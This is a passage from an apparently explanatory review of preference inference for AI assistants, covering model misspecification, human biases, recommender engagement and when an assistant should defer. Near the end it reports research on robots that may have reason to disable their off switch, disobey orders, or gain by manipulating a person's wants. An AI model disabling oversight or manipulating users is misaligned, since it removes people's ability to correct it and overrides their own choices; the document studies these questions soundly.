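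A slightly wrong discount factor can mislead the assistant because potential shaping cancels out at only one discount factor, as with the doughnut worth 505 now and −1,004 an hour later. One of their examples has three states, which we can call work, the gym and home. Sam can go straight home from work or stop at the gym on the way. The assistant assumes a discount factor of 0.90, but Sam's is 0.89. Take any reward function that explains Sam's choices at 0.90, add $0.9x$ to the reward for going to the gym, and subtract $x$ from the reward for going home from there. At 0.90 the changes cancel, so the assistant can't tell the two reward functions apart. At 0.89, the value of the gym route changes by $0.9x - 0.89x = 0.01x$, a gain of 10 if $x$ is 1,000 and a loss of 10 if $x$ is −1,000.

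If the error in the discount factor were smaller, a larger $x$ would have the same effect. Because $x$ can be positive or negative, it can push the reward towards either of two opposite extremes, at least one of which is 0.71 or more from the truth.

Their example for dynamics is a slippery floor, on which someone who tries to go right moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for each of these moves, and another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. Both give the opposite values for the corresponding moves to the left. The two functions explain the same behaviour on the slippery floor, but on a dry floor the first favours going right and the second favours going left. An assistant that thinks the floor is dry when it is slippery can therefore get the person's wishes backwards.

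Skalse and Abate also prove that small errors in observing the policy can cause large errors in the inferred reward. If Sam is almost indifferent and buys doughnuts 50.1% of the time, an assistant that records 49.9% will conclude that Sam prefers salad. This is a complete reversal under STARC, which doesn't measure how much is at stake, but the mistake would hardly matter to Sam.

### Why the results don't conflict

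In the gym example, changing $x$ doesn't affect the model's predictions, so the curve in Hong and colleagues' condition is flat in that direction. That makes $c$ zero, and their bound guarantees nothing. They set this problem aside by assuming that an assistant with the right model would learn the true reward from the data. Each of their test problems has only one unknown number, so none can include an adjustment like $x$. Skalse and Abate allow a reward function to give any value to any step.

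Skalse and Abate also consider the worst case, in which a single bad pair of reward functions is enough to rule out a guarantee. An assistant that favours small or simple rewards wouldn't normally infer the huge, nearly cancelling ones in the gym example. Skalse and Abate accept that inference will probably be accurate if the true reward is likely to belong to a limited set, the assistant chooses from the same set, and the model is robust within it. But it is hard to know whether the set contains what the person really wants.

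The hopeful result seems the better guide for an assistant that orders lunch and describes food by a few sensible features. The pessimistic one matters more for a flexible reward model, or for decisions such as whether to spend years training for a career, where large drawbacks and large delayed benefits may nearly balance. Leaving ordinary biases out of the human model can also do serious damage. Chan and colleagues found that their assistant did worse than if it hadn't observed the person at all.

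### What the person knew and planned

Some errors in the model concern the person's circumstances. In *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who walks to a café that has already closed. An assistant that assumes the person knew it was closed might infer that they like going for walks. If someone keeps forgetting their passwords, an assistant that watches their key presses might infer that they enjoy resetting passwords.

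Long-term plans cause a different problem. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which they enjoy boring tasks predicts 99% of their days correctly. A model that has the goal right but gets two days wrong scores only 98%, so an engineer who chooses by accuracy will choose the first model, which is wrong about what the person wants. That model would predict that the person will keep doing the task even after a shortcut to the goal becomes available.

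A better model might predict finer details more accurately, such as how the person goes about the task. Steinhardt and Evans accept that it might but aren't confident, since language models that ignored grammatical structure had predicted text better than models that included it. The available data are also a problem, because companies have many short records of different people but few long records of one person, and online records may show the studying but not the exam.

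Steinhardt and Evans also simulated someone with nine days to finish a tedious piece of work, who cares about it but leaves it until the last day. After six days, a model that allowed only for random errors assigned a very high probability to the person not caring. When the person finished the work, the model attributed the whole delay to random error, and its estimate returned to roughly its starting value. A model that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never assigned a high probability to the person not caring. An assistant using the simpler model might have cleared the work from the person's calendar on day six.

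### What the person could choose from

An assistant can also be wrong about which options a person considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught their eye, without noticing a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will infer that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

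Freedman and colleagues simulated this kind of mistake on four 20-by-20 grids containing lava. Each simulated person chose the best route from their own list, and the robot interpreted the choice using a different list. The table shows how much reward the robot lost on average compared with a robot that had the right list. A negative number means the mistake helped.

| Robot's mistake about the options | Was the best option open to the person? | Average loss |
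|---|---|---|
| Left some out | Yes | 0.04 |
| Added some | Yes | −0.04 |
| Left some out and added others | Yes | −0.001 |
| Added some | No | 0.23 |
| Left some out and added others | No | 2.06 |

The median loss was zero for every type of mistake, so most mistakes didn't matter. The average in the last row is high because of a few very large losses, the largest of which was 24.7. These can happen when the person chooses what is actually the worst of the options the robot thinks they had. Suppose Sam sees only a doughnut and a stale sandwich and takes the doughnut, although Sam would have preferred soup or salad. If the robot thinks the options were doughnut, soup and salad, it will conclude that Sam likes doughnuts best, when Sam likes them least of the three.

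Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few. If the assistant's list had included the stale sandwich, it would at least have learned that Sam prefers a doughnut to the sandwich. But the robot in the peanut example went wrong by assuming too many options, so a long list prevents the worst errors but not the common ones. The experiment used random lists, so it also doesn't show how often each mistake happens in real life. If the person picks something that isn't on the list, the assistant can easily detect that the list is wrong and fall back on a safe default.

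### Keeping every reward that fits

Instead of choosing one reward function, an assistant can keep all the ones that remain plausible. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do this without modelling how people make mistakes. For each person $k$, someone states a limit $\epsilon_k$ on how far that person's behaviour falls short of the best. The assistant keeps every reward function $r$ that respects all the limits:

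$$\max_\pi V_r(\pi) - V_r(\pi_k) \le \epsilon_k \quad \text{for every person } k.$$

Suppose Sam buys doughnuts 80% of the time and the limit on Sam's average loss is 0.5. If doughnuts are better by $d$, Sam loses $0.2d$ on average by sometimes buying salad, so $d$ can be at most 2.5. If salad is better by $d$, Sam loses $0.8d$ on average, so $d$ can be at most 0.625. The assistant therefore treats every value in this range as possible, from salad being better by 0.625 to doughnuts being better by 2.5. This range allows for temptation as well as noise, but the assistant can't determine from it which food to order.

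Adding people can only shrink the set, and if the limits are correct, it never excludes the true reward. Kim and colleagues prove that the set can shrink towards rewards that make the right policy optimal, even if nobody in the data is close to optimal, provided that people's combined strengths cover enough of the task. They tested this on a grid with 20 portals, where each simulated person knew how to use only one. They measured how far the truly best behaviour fell short of optimal under the inferred reward. This shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one person to 0.043 with 20. With maximum-entropy IRL, a common method that models people as choosing noisily, it dropped only from 0.564 to 0.550.

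They also trained a small language model to judge answers to arithmetic tasks that needed five tools, using five simulated people who each knew one tool. The model ranked a perfect answer above a nearly perfect one 70% of the time, compared with 32% for the maximum-entropy version.

The method depends on the limits, because a limit that is too strict can exclude the true reward and one that is too loose excludes very little. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking performance. This works for arithmetic because the answers are known. For Sam, setting the limit means specifying how much Sam could lose through lapses, which is part of what the assistant was supposed to find out.

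The method also assumes that everyone wants the same thing. Suppose Ana buys salad 90% of the time, and both she and Sam have a limit of 0.1. The only values that fit both put doughnuts and salad within about 0.13 of each other. The assistant would conclude that neither cares much which they eat, even if both have strong and opposite tastes.

The assistant still has to act, and the set always includes a reward function that values everything equally. Kim and colleagues choose the reward under which the people in the data most outperform a deliberately poor policy. Another option is to plan for the worst reward in the set, but *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) shows that this can fail unless the rewards have a maximum size, because otherwise any policy can look arbitrarily bad under some reward in the set.

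A different remedy is to train a system on behaviour for which the rewards are already known, as *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) does. The system then needs no assumed human model, but nobody has the rewards to train on for preferences like Sam's.

More data about Sam won't correct a wrong model either. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) bounds the error from limited data, but notes that the reward a wrong model implies need not be the person's own. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) does allow for a wrong model. It lets the assistant choose the conditions under which it watches someone, such as different road surfaces in a driving simulator. The assistant first tries each condition in turn, then picks whichever should reveal most about the parts of the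 reward that are still uncertain.

If the human model is right and the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the loss from using the inferred reward in any of those conditions shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. In tests, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives. If the model is wrong, say because it assumes the wrong $\beta$, the guarantee still holds, but with an extra error proportional to how far the person falls short of what the model counts as best. Watching for longer would not reduce this error, which may be small for a driver who makes occasional slips but could be large for someone who gives in to temptation four days in five.

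## Evidence that can tell a preference from a mistake

More purchases won't show whether Sam is making a mistake by buying doughnuts, but other kinds of evidence might. Each kind helps only if the assistant also assumes something about how it relates to what Sam wants.

### Tasks where the goal is known

An assistant could start by watching people make choices where their goal is clear. Almost everyone wants to pay less for identical electricity, so the assistant could watch Sam choose a tariff, learn what mistakes Sam makes, and allow for the same mistakes when it interprets Sam's lunch choices.

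In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this idea with simulated people on 14-by-14 grids, where seven squares carried rewards or penalties and a move sometimes went sideways instead of in the chosen direction. One person planned perfectly. The other five were, respectively, naive about temptation, sophisticated about temptation, short-sighted, overconfident that the most likely outcome would happen, and underconfident that it would. Each of the six also had a noisy version, for a total of twelve.

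Both of their algorithms use a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and outputs a policy. Training can adjust the network, so that it plans as the person does, or adjust the rewards, so that the network's output matches what the person did. The first algorithm needs some tasks with known rewards:

1. Train the network on 7,000 grids with known rewards until it reproduces the person's policies.
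2. Keep the network fixed and, on 1,000 other grids, adjust the rewards until its output matches the person's behaviour.

The second needs no known rewards but assumes that the person is close to perfect:

1. Simulate a perfect planner on 7,000 random grids and train the network to copy it.
2. Keep the network fixed and infer rewards from the person's behaviour on 8,000 grids.
3. Adjust the network and the rewards together to fit that behaviour better.

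To score each method, the researchers computed the best plan for the rewards it inferred and measured what share of the maximum true reward that plan earned. The first algorithm averaged 89.5% and the second about 86%. The same network averaged 79.7% when they trained it on the assumption that choices are noisy, and 67.0% on the assumption that choices are perfect.

However, a network plans only approximately. When the person really was perfect, an exact planner that assumed perfection earned 98.1%, about 11 points more than the first algorithm. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss dwarfs the benefit of learning the bias. Their full results are more mixed:

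| Simulated person | Exact planner, assumes perfection | Network, assumes noisy choice | Network, learns from known rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 98.1% | 73.9% | 86.9% |
| Naive about temptation | 96.1% | 74.4% | 91.1% |
| Overconfident | 97.5% | 70.7% | 82.1% |
| Naive and noisy | 47.7% | 77.3% | 98.5% |
| Overconfident and noisy | 8.7% | 84.1% | 79.2% |
| Average of all twelve | 71.9% | 79.7% | 89.5% |

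For people who were biased but not noisy, ignoring the bias and planning exactly worked better. This may be because most of them still reached the best square in the end, which was enough to reveal where it was. With noise, the exact planner often failed badly. The comparison leaves out an exact planner that allows for noise, which would have been a fairer baseline.

Shah told Filan that without its starting point, the second algorithm inferred worthless rewards. Yet the network that learned planner and rewards together from scratch was the best at predicting people's moves after the walls had changed. It predicted 72% of the perfect planner's moves, against 62% for the first algorithm. The best predictor was therefore wrong about what people wanted, as in Steinhardt and Evans' example of the boring task.

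Shah and colleagues recommend a middle way between learning everything from data and building in known biases. They also call it a strong assumption that people plan the same way across tasks. Sam, for example, may be careful with electricity tariffs but weak-willed at a lunch counter. Assuming that people are nearly perfect is no safer, because a Sam who wants salad but buys doughnuts four days in five is far from perfect.

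### A biased person in one world, an unbiased one in another

Some errors arise before a choice, in how people experience the results of earlier choices. Suppose the canteen's soup is good on 60% of days and its curry on 20%, but Sam remembers half of all bad lunches as good. The soup then seems good to Sam 60 + 20 = 80% of the time, and the curry 20 + 40 = 60% of the time. Sam would have the same impressions with an accurate memory if the soup really were good on 80% of days and the curry on 60%.

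Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove that nobody could tell these two people apart by watching what they choose. In general, if someone registers a success as a success with probability $u$, and a failure as a success with probability $v$, an option that succeeds at rate $\mu$ seems to succeed at rate

$$\nu = u\mu + v(1-\mu).$$

In the example, $u = 1$ and $v = 0.5$. The people in the model learn by *Thompson sampling*. Before each choice, they draw a plausible success rate for every option from their current beliefs and pick the option with the highest draw.

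The proof compares the two people's choices one at a time. They start with the same beliefs, so they make each first choice with the same probability. For any given choice, they are equally likely to register a success, so their beliefs change in the same way. Their second choices then have the same probabilities, and so does every later choice. An observer who initially thought there was a 50% chance that Sam was biased would still think so after watching a thousand lunches. In simulations, statistical classifiers and a small language model, Qwen3-4B, were correct about half the time.

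This bias is fairly harmless in Sam's case, since Sam still learns that the soup is better. The options stay in the correct order whenever $u$ is larger than $v$. But with $u = 0.3$ and $v = 0.8$, the soup would seem good 50% of the time and the curry 70%. Sam would come to favour the curry, and an assistant would wrongly infer that the curry was usually better.

The theorem applies to an observer who sees choices but not their results. Biechy and colleagues found that an observer who also saw the true results could work out who was biased. An assistant may therefore learn more about Sam's memory by finding out how good the soup is than by recording more of Sam's orders. Other customers could help, since they eat the same soup, unless they all misremember it the same way.

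### Testing people with forced failures

Confirmation bias is different because it depends on what the person already believes. In Biechy and colleagues' model, people register every success, but the surer they are that an option is good, the more likely they are to mistake its failures for successes. In one simulation, 1,824 of 4,000 biased people got stuck on an option that worked half the time and became almost certain that it always worked. In another, biased people had lost 17 times as much as unbiased people after 1,000 choices.

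An observer can expose this bias by deliberately making an option fail. Suppose Sam's opinion of the soup is equivalent to having had 5 good lunches and 1 bad one, so Sam expects it to be good 83% of the time. The canteen then serves Sam 16 bad soups in a row. If Sam is unbiased, the tally is now 5 good and 17 bad, so Sam expects good soup 23% of the time and probably orders something else. If Sam mistakes every bad soup for a good one, the tally is 21 good and 1 bad, so Sam expects good soup 95% of the time and orders it again.

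If the biased person starts out confident enough, the observer can make this test's error as small as they like by lengthening the run of failures. The proof guaranteed 95% accuracy with 260 failures, but in simulations 16 were enough. A gentler version lets people choose freely and spoils the soup only when they order it. This version took 27 rounds. An unbiased person got only 9.6 bad soups on average because they soon stopped ordering it, while a biased person who kept ordering it would get 27.

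These figures are for an extreme bias. With the settings Biechy and colleagues used, a person who expected success 83% of the time would notice only one failure in 3,600. When the person would notice one in 12, the two versions took 18 and 34 rounds to reach the target. At one in 9, the forced version took 24 rounds, and the gentler one hadn't reached the target after 600. When Qwen3-4B played the user, it reported at most 35% of failures as successes, a far weaker bias than any of these. So the test is best at finding people who hardly notice failure.

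Forcing failures can also miss a fixed bias completely. Suppose Sam always recognises bad soup but remembers a quarter of the good soups as bad, so soup that is good 80% of the time seems good only 60% of the time. He would judge a forced failure to be bad, and so would an unbiased Sam in a canteen where the soup really is good 60% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that no schedule of forced failures can tell the two Sams apart. Forced successes should, because only the biased Sam would misremember some of them, but the paper doesn't analyse that test.

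If the biased Sam instead remembers half of the bad soups as good, as in the first example, forced failures do separate the two cases, because the unbiased Sam remembers them all as bad. How many failures this would take is an open question, and so is whether an observer could detect confirmation bias without intervening.

Biechy and colleagues don't recommend trying this on real users. They expect that even 16 failures in a row would frustrate people, make them lose trust in the system or lead them to stop using it. They would prohibit made-up outcomes and allow testing only with consent and when little is at stake. Finding a bias also doesn't correct it. And the test relies on an assumption about preferences, that Sam orders the soup to have a good lunch. Someone who kept ordering it out of loyalty to the cook would look biased.

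### Choosing what to watch and what to ask

Changing someone's surroundings is less intrusive than faking failures. Villin and colleagues' method picks the conditions under which an assistant watches someone. When they tried it on sets of 100 random mazes, it often picked mazes in which every goal was out of reach. The simulated person wandered aimlessly in these mazes, which showed that all the squares they could reach were worth the same to them.

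This method, like changing the doughnut recipe, helps only if the assistant knows how the person plans. If Sam were equally tempted in every canteen, the assistant would mistake the temptation for a preference.

An assistant can also ask about whatever a person's behaviour left unclear. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes someone teaching a robot to carry coffee. The teacher keeps the mug away from a laptop but pays little attention to how close it gets to people. The teacher may care about people just as much but have had too many things to watch at once.

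The robot sorts the task's features into those the person taught well, those they neglected and those that don't matter. It keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards what it learned about the neglected ones, and assumes that the rest have almost no effect on the reward. Because its remaining uncertainty is about the neglected features, the most informative question is a choice between two routes that differ in those features. The robot also tells the person which feature it is unsure about.

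In simulations, the rewards learned this way were on average 13% better after five questions than those from standard preference learning, and 30.8% better in the best case. In a study with 12 people, the new starting beliefs and the explanations each improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for both). The explanations also made the questions easier to answer (p = 0.002).

However, the researchers made the robot's job easier by telling participants what to want and giving the robot the correct list of neglected features. In practice, the robot has to work out the list from inconsistent behaviour, which can mean that the person wasn't paying attention to a feature or that they don't care about it. Merker and colleagues use a language model to identify which features are relevant to the task. For Sam, the model's output on whether health matters at lunch would become the normative assumption.

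Telling people what to focus on can also distort their answers. In simulations with one neglected feature, the learned reward improved over the first few questions and then got worse, because the answers no longer showed how that feature compared with the others. One participant wasn't sure how much weight to give the feature the robot had named.

### What uncertain decisions reveal

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) shows that an observer can learn more about people's preferences from decisions they make under uncertainty, even without asking them questions. A doctor's decision shows how they weigh a missed heart attack against unnecessary treatment only when the diagnosis is uncertain, because any doctor would treat a patient who was certainly having a heart attack and none would treat one who certainly wasn't.

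Let $h$ be the probability that the patient is having a heart attack. Let $c$ be the cost of treating someone unnecessarily and $1-c$ the cost of missing a heart attack, on a scale where the two add up to 1. Treating has an average cost of $(1-h)c$, and not treating has an average cost of $h(1-c)$. Treating is at least as good when

$$(1-h)\,c \le h\,(1-c), \quad\text{that is, when } h \ge c.$$

A doctor who treats everyone with a risk of 20% or more therefore has a $c$ of 0.2, and counts a missed heart attack as four times as bad as unnecessary treatment. An observer needs fewer decisions to find this threshold when more cases fall near it, and can't find it if every case is clear-cut.

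Laidlaw and Russell also prove that this can work for some doctors who decide badly. A doctor might ignore certain test results but make the best use of the rest. If the observer knows which results the doctor ignores, it can recover $c$ exactly. It can sometimes do so even without knowing this, if the possible ways of deciding are similar enough to one another.

The method requires the observer to know the true risks and the doctor to judge them correctly, apart from any information the doctor ignores. Suppose a doctor has a $c$ of 0.4 but mistakes a 20% risk for a 40% one. This doctor starts treating at a true risk of 20%, so the observer would infer a $c$ of 0.2 and confuse an error about the odds with a preference for one kind of mistake over another.

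### When engagement isn't value

Recommender systems have the same problem with videos that the assistant has with doughnuts. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps. The guest may want more, or may hope the host will move the bowl away.

Their model divides each user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. Each item, such as a video, has a probability $p$ of making the impulsive self go straight on to the next. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self gets an average value of $\bar v$ from each item and gives up $W$, the value of doing something else. After each item, the reflective self still wants another with probability $q$.

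A session therefore has two parts. The user first watches $1/(1-q)$ items on average that they want to watch, and then $p/(1-p)$ more because they can't stop. The expected benefit $S$ and session length $T$ are

$$S = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}, \qquad T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Take a user who wants 10 videos, each worth 1.5, when spending the same time on something else is worth 1. If the videos never tempt the impulsive self to keep watching, the user watches 10 and gains 5. A platform could raise the number watched to 14 in two ways. If it finds more interesting videos, so that the user wants 14, the gain rises to 7. If it finds videos that are harder to stop watching, with $p = 0.8$, the user watches four unwanted ones and the gain falls to 1. Both changes produce the same session length, so the platform can't tell from session length whether it has helped the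 user.

If the platform keeps making its videos harder to stop watching, sessions get longer until the user watches 15 videos and gains nothing. Beyond that point, the reflective self expects opening the app to leave the user worse off, so the user stays away. The platform would see engagement rise steadily and then drop to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform only wants to make users happy, so the harm comes from its model of users, not from greed.

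They suggest asking users how much they had wanted to watch. If someone who watched 14 videos says they had wanted to watch 10, four were unwanted. Minimising unwanted viewing shouldn't be the platform's only goal, though, because the easiest way to achieve it is to have no users. The model assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the real ones, so Bernheim's doubts about always trusting the long-term view apply here too.

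### Signals people give on purpose

Platforms can also look for an action whose meaning is fairly clear. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) assumed that nobody clicks the "See less often" button on a Twitter notification they value. With that assumption and three days of data, they estimated how likely a user was to value a notification, given the user's other actions on it.

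The model's estimate of the probability that a user valued a notification started at 50%. It rose to 65% if the user clicked on the notification, 84% if they followed a link in the tweet and 93% if they replied. In an earlier version, a click lowered the estimate to 32%. This happened because people often open a notification before deciding that they want fewer like it, so clicks and "See less often" tend to go together. Once the researchers changed the model's assumptions about why people click to account for this, a click raised the estimate with the same data.

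The model also required a rough estimate of how often people valued notifications in general. Milli and colleagues assumed that people valued half of the notifications an algorithm had picked and none of those Twitter had sent at random. They rejected likes as a starting point because people also use them to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation. Their evidence for the model is that it ranks actions sensibly. They didn't test whether people were better off with notifications chosen this way.

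Signals like this also help only if the platform acts on them. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) reports an audit of TikTok in which accounts engaged with a topic and then signalled that they had lost interest. In one experiment, explicit signals reduced videos on the topic to a level not significantly different from that of an account with no personalisation. In most runs, explicit signals worked better than implicit ones. The effect didn't always last. Cooking and fitness videos came back consistently after implicit signals and twice after explicit ones, while sports betting videos came back less often. The audit measured only what the feed showed, so it doesn't show whether a real user would have been happier.

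### When to believe what people say

What people say is better evidence of their preferences than what they do if the error happens between judging and acting. If Sam thinks salad would be better but gives in to temptation at the counter, asking Sam somewhere else avoids that temptation. The same applies to a user who watches four videos too many and can say so afterwards.

Asking Sam doesn't help if the error is in what Sam believes or remembers. The Sam who remembers half of the bad lunches as good will say the soup is good 80% of the time, and will order it accordingly. The answer matches the orders but doesn't confirm them, because both come from the same faulty memory. A record of how the soup actually turned out would be more useful than either.

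Questions can also introduce errors that choices don't have. Laidlaw and Russell prefer to learn from real decisions, partly because people may find it hard to compare options in the abstract. Sam may say "salad" because it sounds better, or because Sam isn't hungry yet. The wording matters too, as Pilli and Nallur found when people made decisions with a chatbot. Surveys also produce far less data than clicks, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys mainly to check whether engagement is a good guide to value for a particular kind of content, and relying on engagement where it is.

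An assistant could do something similar by asking Sam at several times. If Sam says "salad" in the morning, in the queue and after eating a doughnut, temptation explains the doughnut much better than taste does. If Sam says "salad" in the morning but "doughnut" in the queue, the assistant still has to decide which answer to believe.

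## When an assistant should defer, advise or override

Suppose an assistant is considering a change to Sam's lunch order that would help Sam (+1) with probability 0.6 and harm Sam (−1) with probability 0.4. If it makes the change without asking, the average result is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. It could instead ask Sam, who gives the wrong answer with probability $e$. A good change then goes ahead with probability $1-e$ and a bad one with probability $e$, so asking is worth

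$$0.6(1-e) - 0.4e = 0.6 - e.$$

Asking is better if Sam's error rate $e$ is below 0.4. If Sam errs 5% of the time, asking is worth 0.55. But an assistant that puts $e$ at 0.45 will calculate that asking is worth only 0.15, so it will override Sam and lose 0.35 on every such decision.

Underestimating Sam's error rate does less harm here. If Sam errs 45% of the time and the assistant's estimate is 5%, it asks when it shouldn't and loses 0.05. As long as Sam's answers are no worse than a coin toss, wrongly asking loses at most 0.1, plus the nuisance of the question, while wrongly overriding can lose up to 0.4.

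More generally, if the change helps with probability $p$, and $p$ is above one half, acting alone is worth $2p-1$ and asking is worth $p-e$. Asking is better when Sam's error rate $e$ is below $1-p$, the chance that the assistant is wrong. An assistant that is 95% sure the change helps should therefore not consult anyone who errs more than 5% of the time, so overconfidence about the change, like underestimating Sam, can make it ask too rarely.

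In the Boltzmann model, error rates of 5% and 45% correspond to a $\beta$ of 2.94 and 0.20, and asking is better if $\beta$ is above 0.41. But errors in this model become rarer as the gap in value grows. If Sam stood to gain or lose 10 from the change instead of 1, he would make errors only 12% of the time with a $\beta$ of 0.20, and the assistant should ask. A low $\beta$ is therefore a reason to override Sam about small things but not about large ones. However, errors caused by temptation or false beliefs may not become rarer as the stakes rise.

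If the assistant puts $e$ above 0.6, its best plan is to ask Sam and do the opposite of what Sam says. Suppose Sam answers questions at the counter the same way Sam chooses lunch there. An assistant that blames temptation for the doughnuts will put $e$ at 0.8 and expect to gain 0.4 by doing the opposite. If Sam likes doughnuts, $e$ is actually 0.2, and doing the opposite loses 0.2, when doing as Sam says would have gained 0.4.

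### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a more general version of this choice. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait while a person decides whether to switch it off. The robot is trying to do what is best for the person but is unsure whether the action would help or harm them. If the person is rational, waiting is never worse, because the person stops the action only if it would be harmful. Waiting is strictly better if the robot assigns some probability to both outcomes.

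For people who make mistakes, they assume that the robot's uncertainty about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The advantage of waiting over the robot's next best option is then

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,E[\dot\pi] - |\mu|\,\Pr(C).$$

Here $\dot\pi$ measures how much more likely the person is to allow the action as its value rises, and $C$ is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains from the information in the person's decision, and the second is what it would lose if it were overruled at random. A robot that is certain what the person wants has a $\sigma^2$ of zero and nothing to learn, so it should wait only for someone who never errs.

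A robot shouldn't always defer to the person it serves. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. Designers could keep a robot deferential by making it less certain than its evidence warrants, but this would make it less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

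Later versions of the game vary what each side knows. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) let the robot learn from a person's noisy comparisons, such as between risottos with different amounts of butter. They again find that the robot has reason to leave its off switch alone only if it remains uncertain about the person's preferences. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that if the person and the robot each see only part of the situation, the robot may have reason to disable the switch even when the person is perfectly rational. For example, Sam might sensibly cancel a soup order without knowing that everything else has sold out.

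### When disobedience helps

An order is also evidence about what the person wants. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a robot that receives an order at each step and decides whether to follow it. The paper compares robots that infer the person's rewards from the orders with one that always obeys. If its model of the person is correct, the best possible robot never does worse on average than the obedient one, and it does better unless the person is perfectly rational. As it learns, it follows fewer orders, until it follows only the right ones. People who make more mistakes eventually gain more from such a robot, but the gain takes longer because their orders are noisier evidence.

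As with Sam's purchases, a wrong $\beta$ doesn't change what a robot does if it adopts the reward that makes the orders most likely. It does affect the robot that would perform best if its model were correct, because that robot also uses its prior beliefs.

If an assistant's model leaves out something the person cares about, the benefit of overriding orders can disappear altogether. Suppose an assistant describes lunches only by price and calories, and Sam avoids nuts. Price and calories don't explain Sam's orders, so the assistant treats many of them as mistakes and starts to override them. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, robots with missing features obeyed too rarely and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they needed to but still did better than the obedient one. Seeing more orders doesn't fix a missing feature, and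 *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a robot with an incomplete model that keeps making bad choices indefinitely.

Milli and colleagues suggest a trial period in which the robot follows every order. For each one, it infers a reward from that order alone and checks whether the order is the best choice under that reward. If too many orders fail the check, the robot's model of the reward probably lacks a feature, and the robot should go on obeying. With a trial of ten orders, this improved results when features were missing and did no harm when they weren't. The check might reveal that the assistant is missing something about nuts, but it wouldn't reveal temptation, because a taste for sugar is enough to explain the doughnuts.

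"Should Robots be Obedient?" concludes that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now. This is sensible when the most likely fault is a gap in the robot's model, but it helps less when the person's orders are mistaken.

### What counts as overriding someone

Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this result has a darker side, since a robot that best served an irrational person would take control away from them. In an appendix, they define overriding in terms of regret. Given a planner-reward pair that fits the person's behaviour, an assistant overrides the reward function if it puts the person in a situation where their own behaviour leads to high regret, meaning that they act badly as judged by that reward function. Their examples range from manipulative advertisements to coercive brain surgery.

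Suppose an app sends Sam a picture of a fresh doughnut every afternoon, and Sam buys one. The app overrides Sam's preferences if Sam wants salad but not if Sam wants doughnuts. To apply the definition of overriding, we must already have chosen a planner-reward pair, and Sam's behaviour doesn't determine which pair to choose.

The definition also has no natural default, so an assistant that merely fails to make someone perfectly rational counts as overriding them. An assistant that secretly altered Sam's mind so that Sam pursued salad flawlessly would not count as overriding Sam, because it would cause no regret. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their definition doesn't capture mental integrity or self-determination.

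They also show that an assistant can have an incentive to manipulate even a rational person. Suppose Sam, left alone, achieves a value of 5. The assistant could instead make Sam want something that is very easy to supply. The result would then be worth 10 by the new want and 4.96 by Sam's original preferences. If the assistant gives a 1% probability to the new want being what Sam really values, manipulation has an expected value of 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 4.96 = 5.01, slightly more than leaving Sam alone.

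### Serving an impulse and correcting a wish

A smoker who wants to quit has bought a packet of cigarettes every two days for years. When they run low, their shopping assistant follows that pattern and orders more, treating an impulse as a wish. Another person begins a religious fast. Their assistant has a year's record of lunches at noon, so it treats the deliberate decision not to order as forgetfulness and sends soup.

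Serving an impulse is usually a harder error to notice and reverse than overriding a deliberate choice. If an assistant orders soup for someone who is fasting, they notice when it arrives, and can send it back and tell the assistant to stop. If it orders cigarettes for a smoker who is trying to quit, they get what they would have bought anyway, so nothing looks wrong, and they have to resist the craving to cancel the order.

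A company that judges its assistant only by clicks may favour recommendations that leave users feeling worse off. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, ran an experiment with 6,488 people. Recommendations based on what people ideally wanted got somewhat fewer clicks than those based on their actual preferences, but people felt better off and thought they had spent their time better.

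A mistaken correction is easy to notice only if the assistant makes it openly. If it leaves doughnuts off the menu it shows Sam, Sam may not realise that the canteen has any. The assistant will then never see Sam choose one, so it loses the evidence that could have shown it was wrong.

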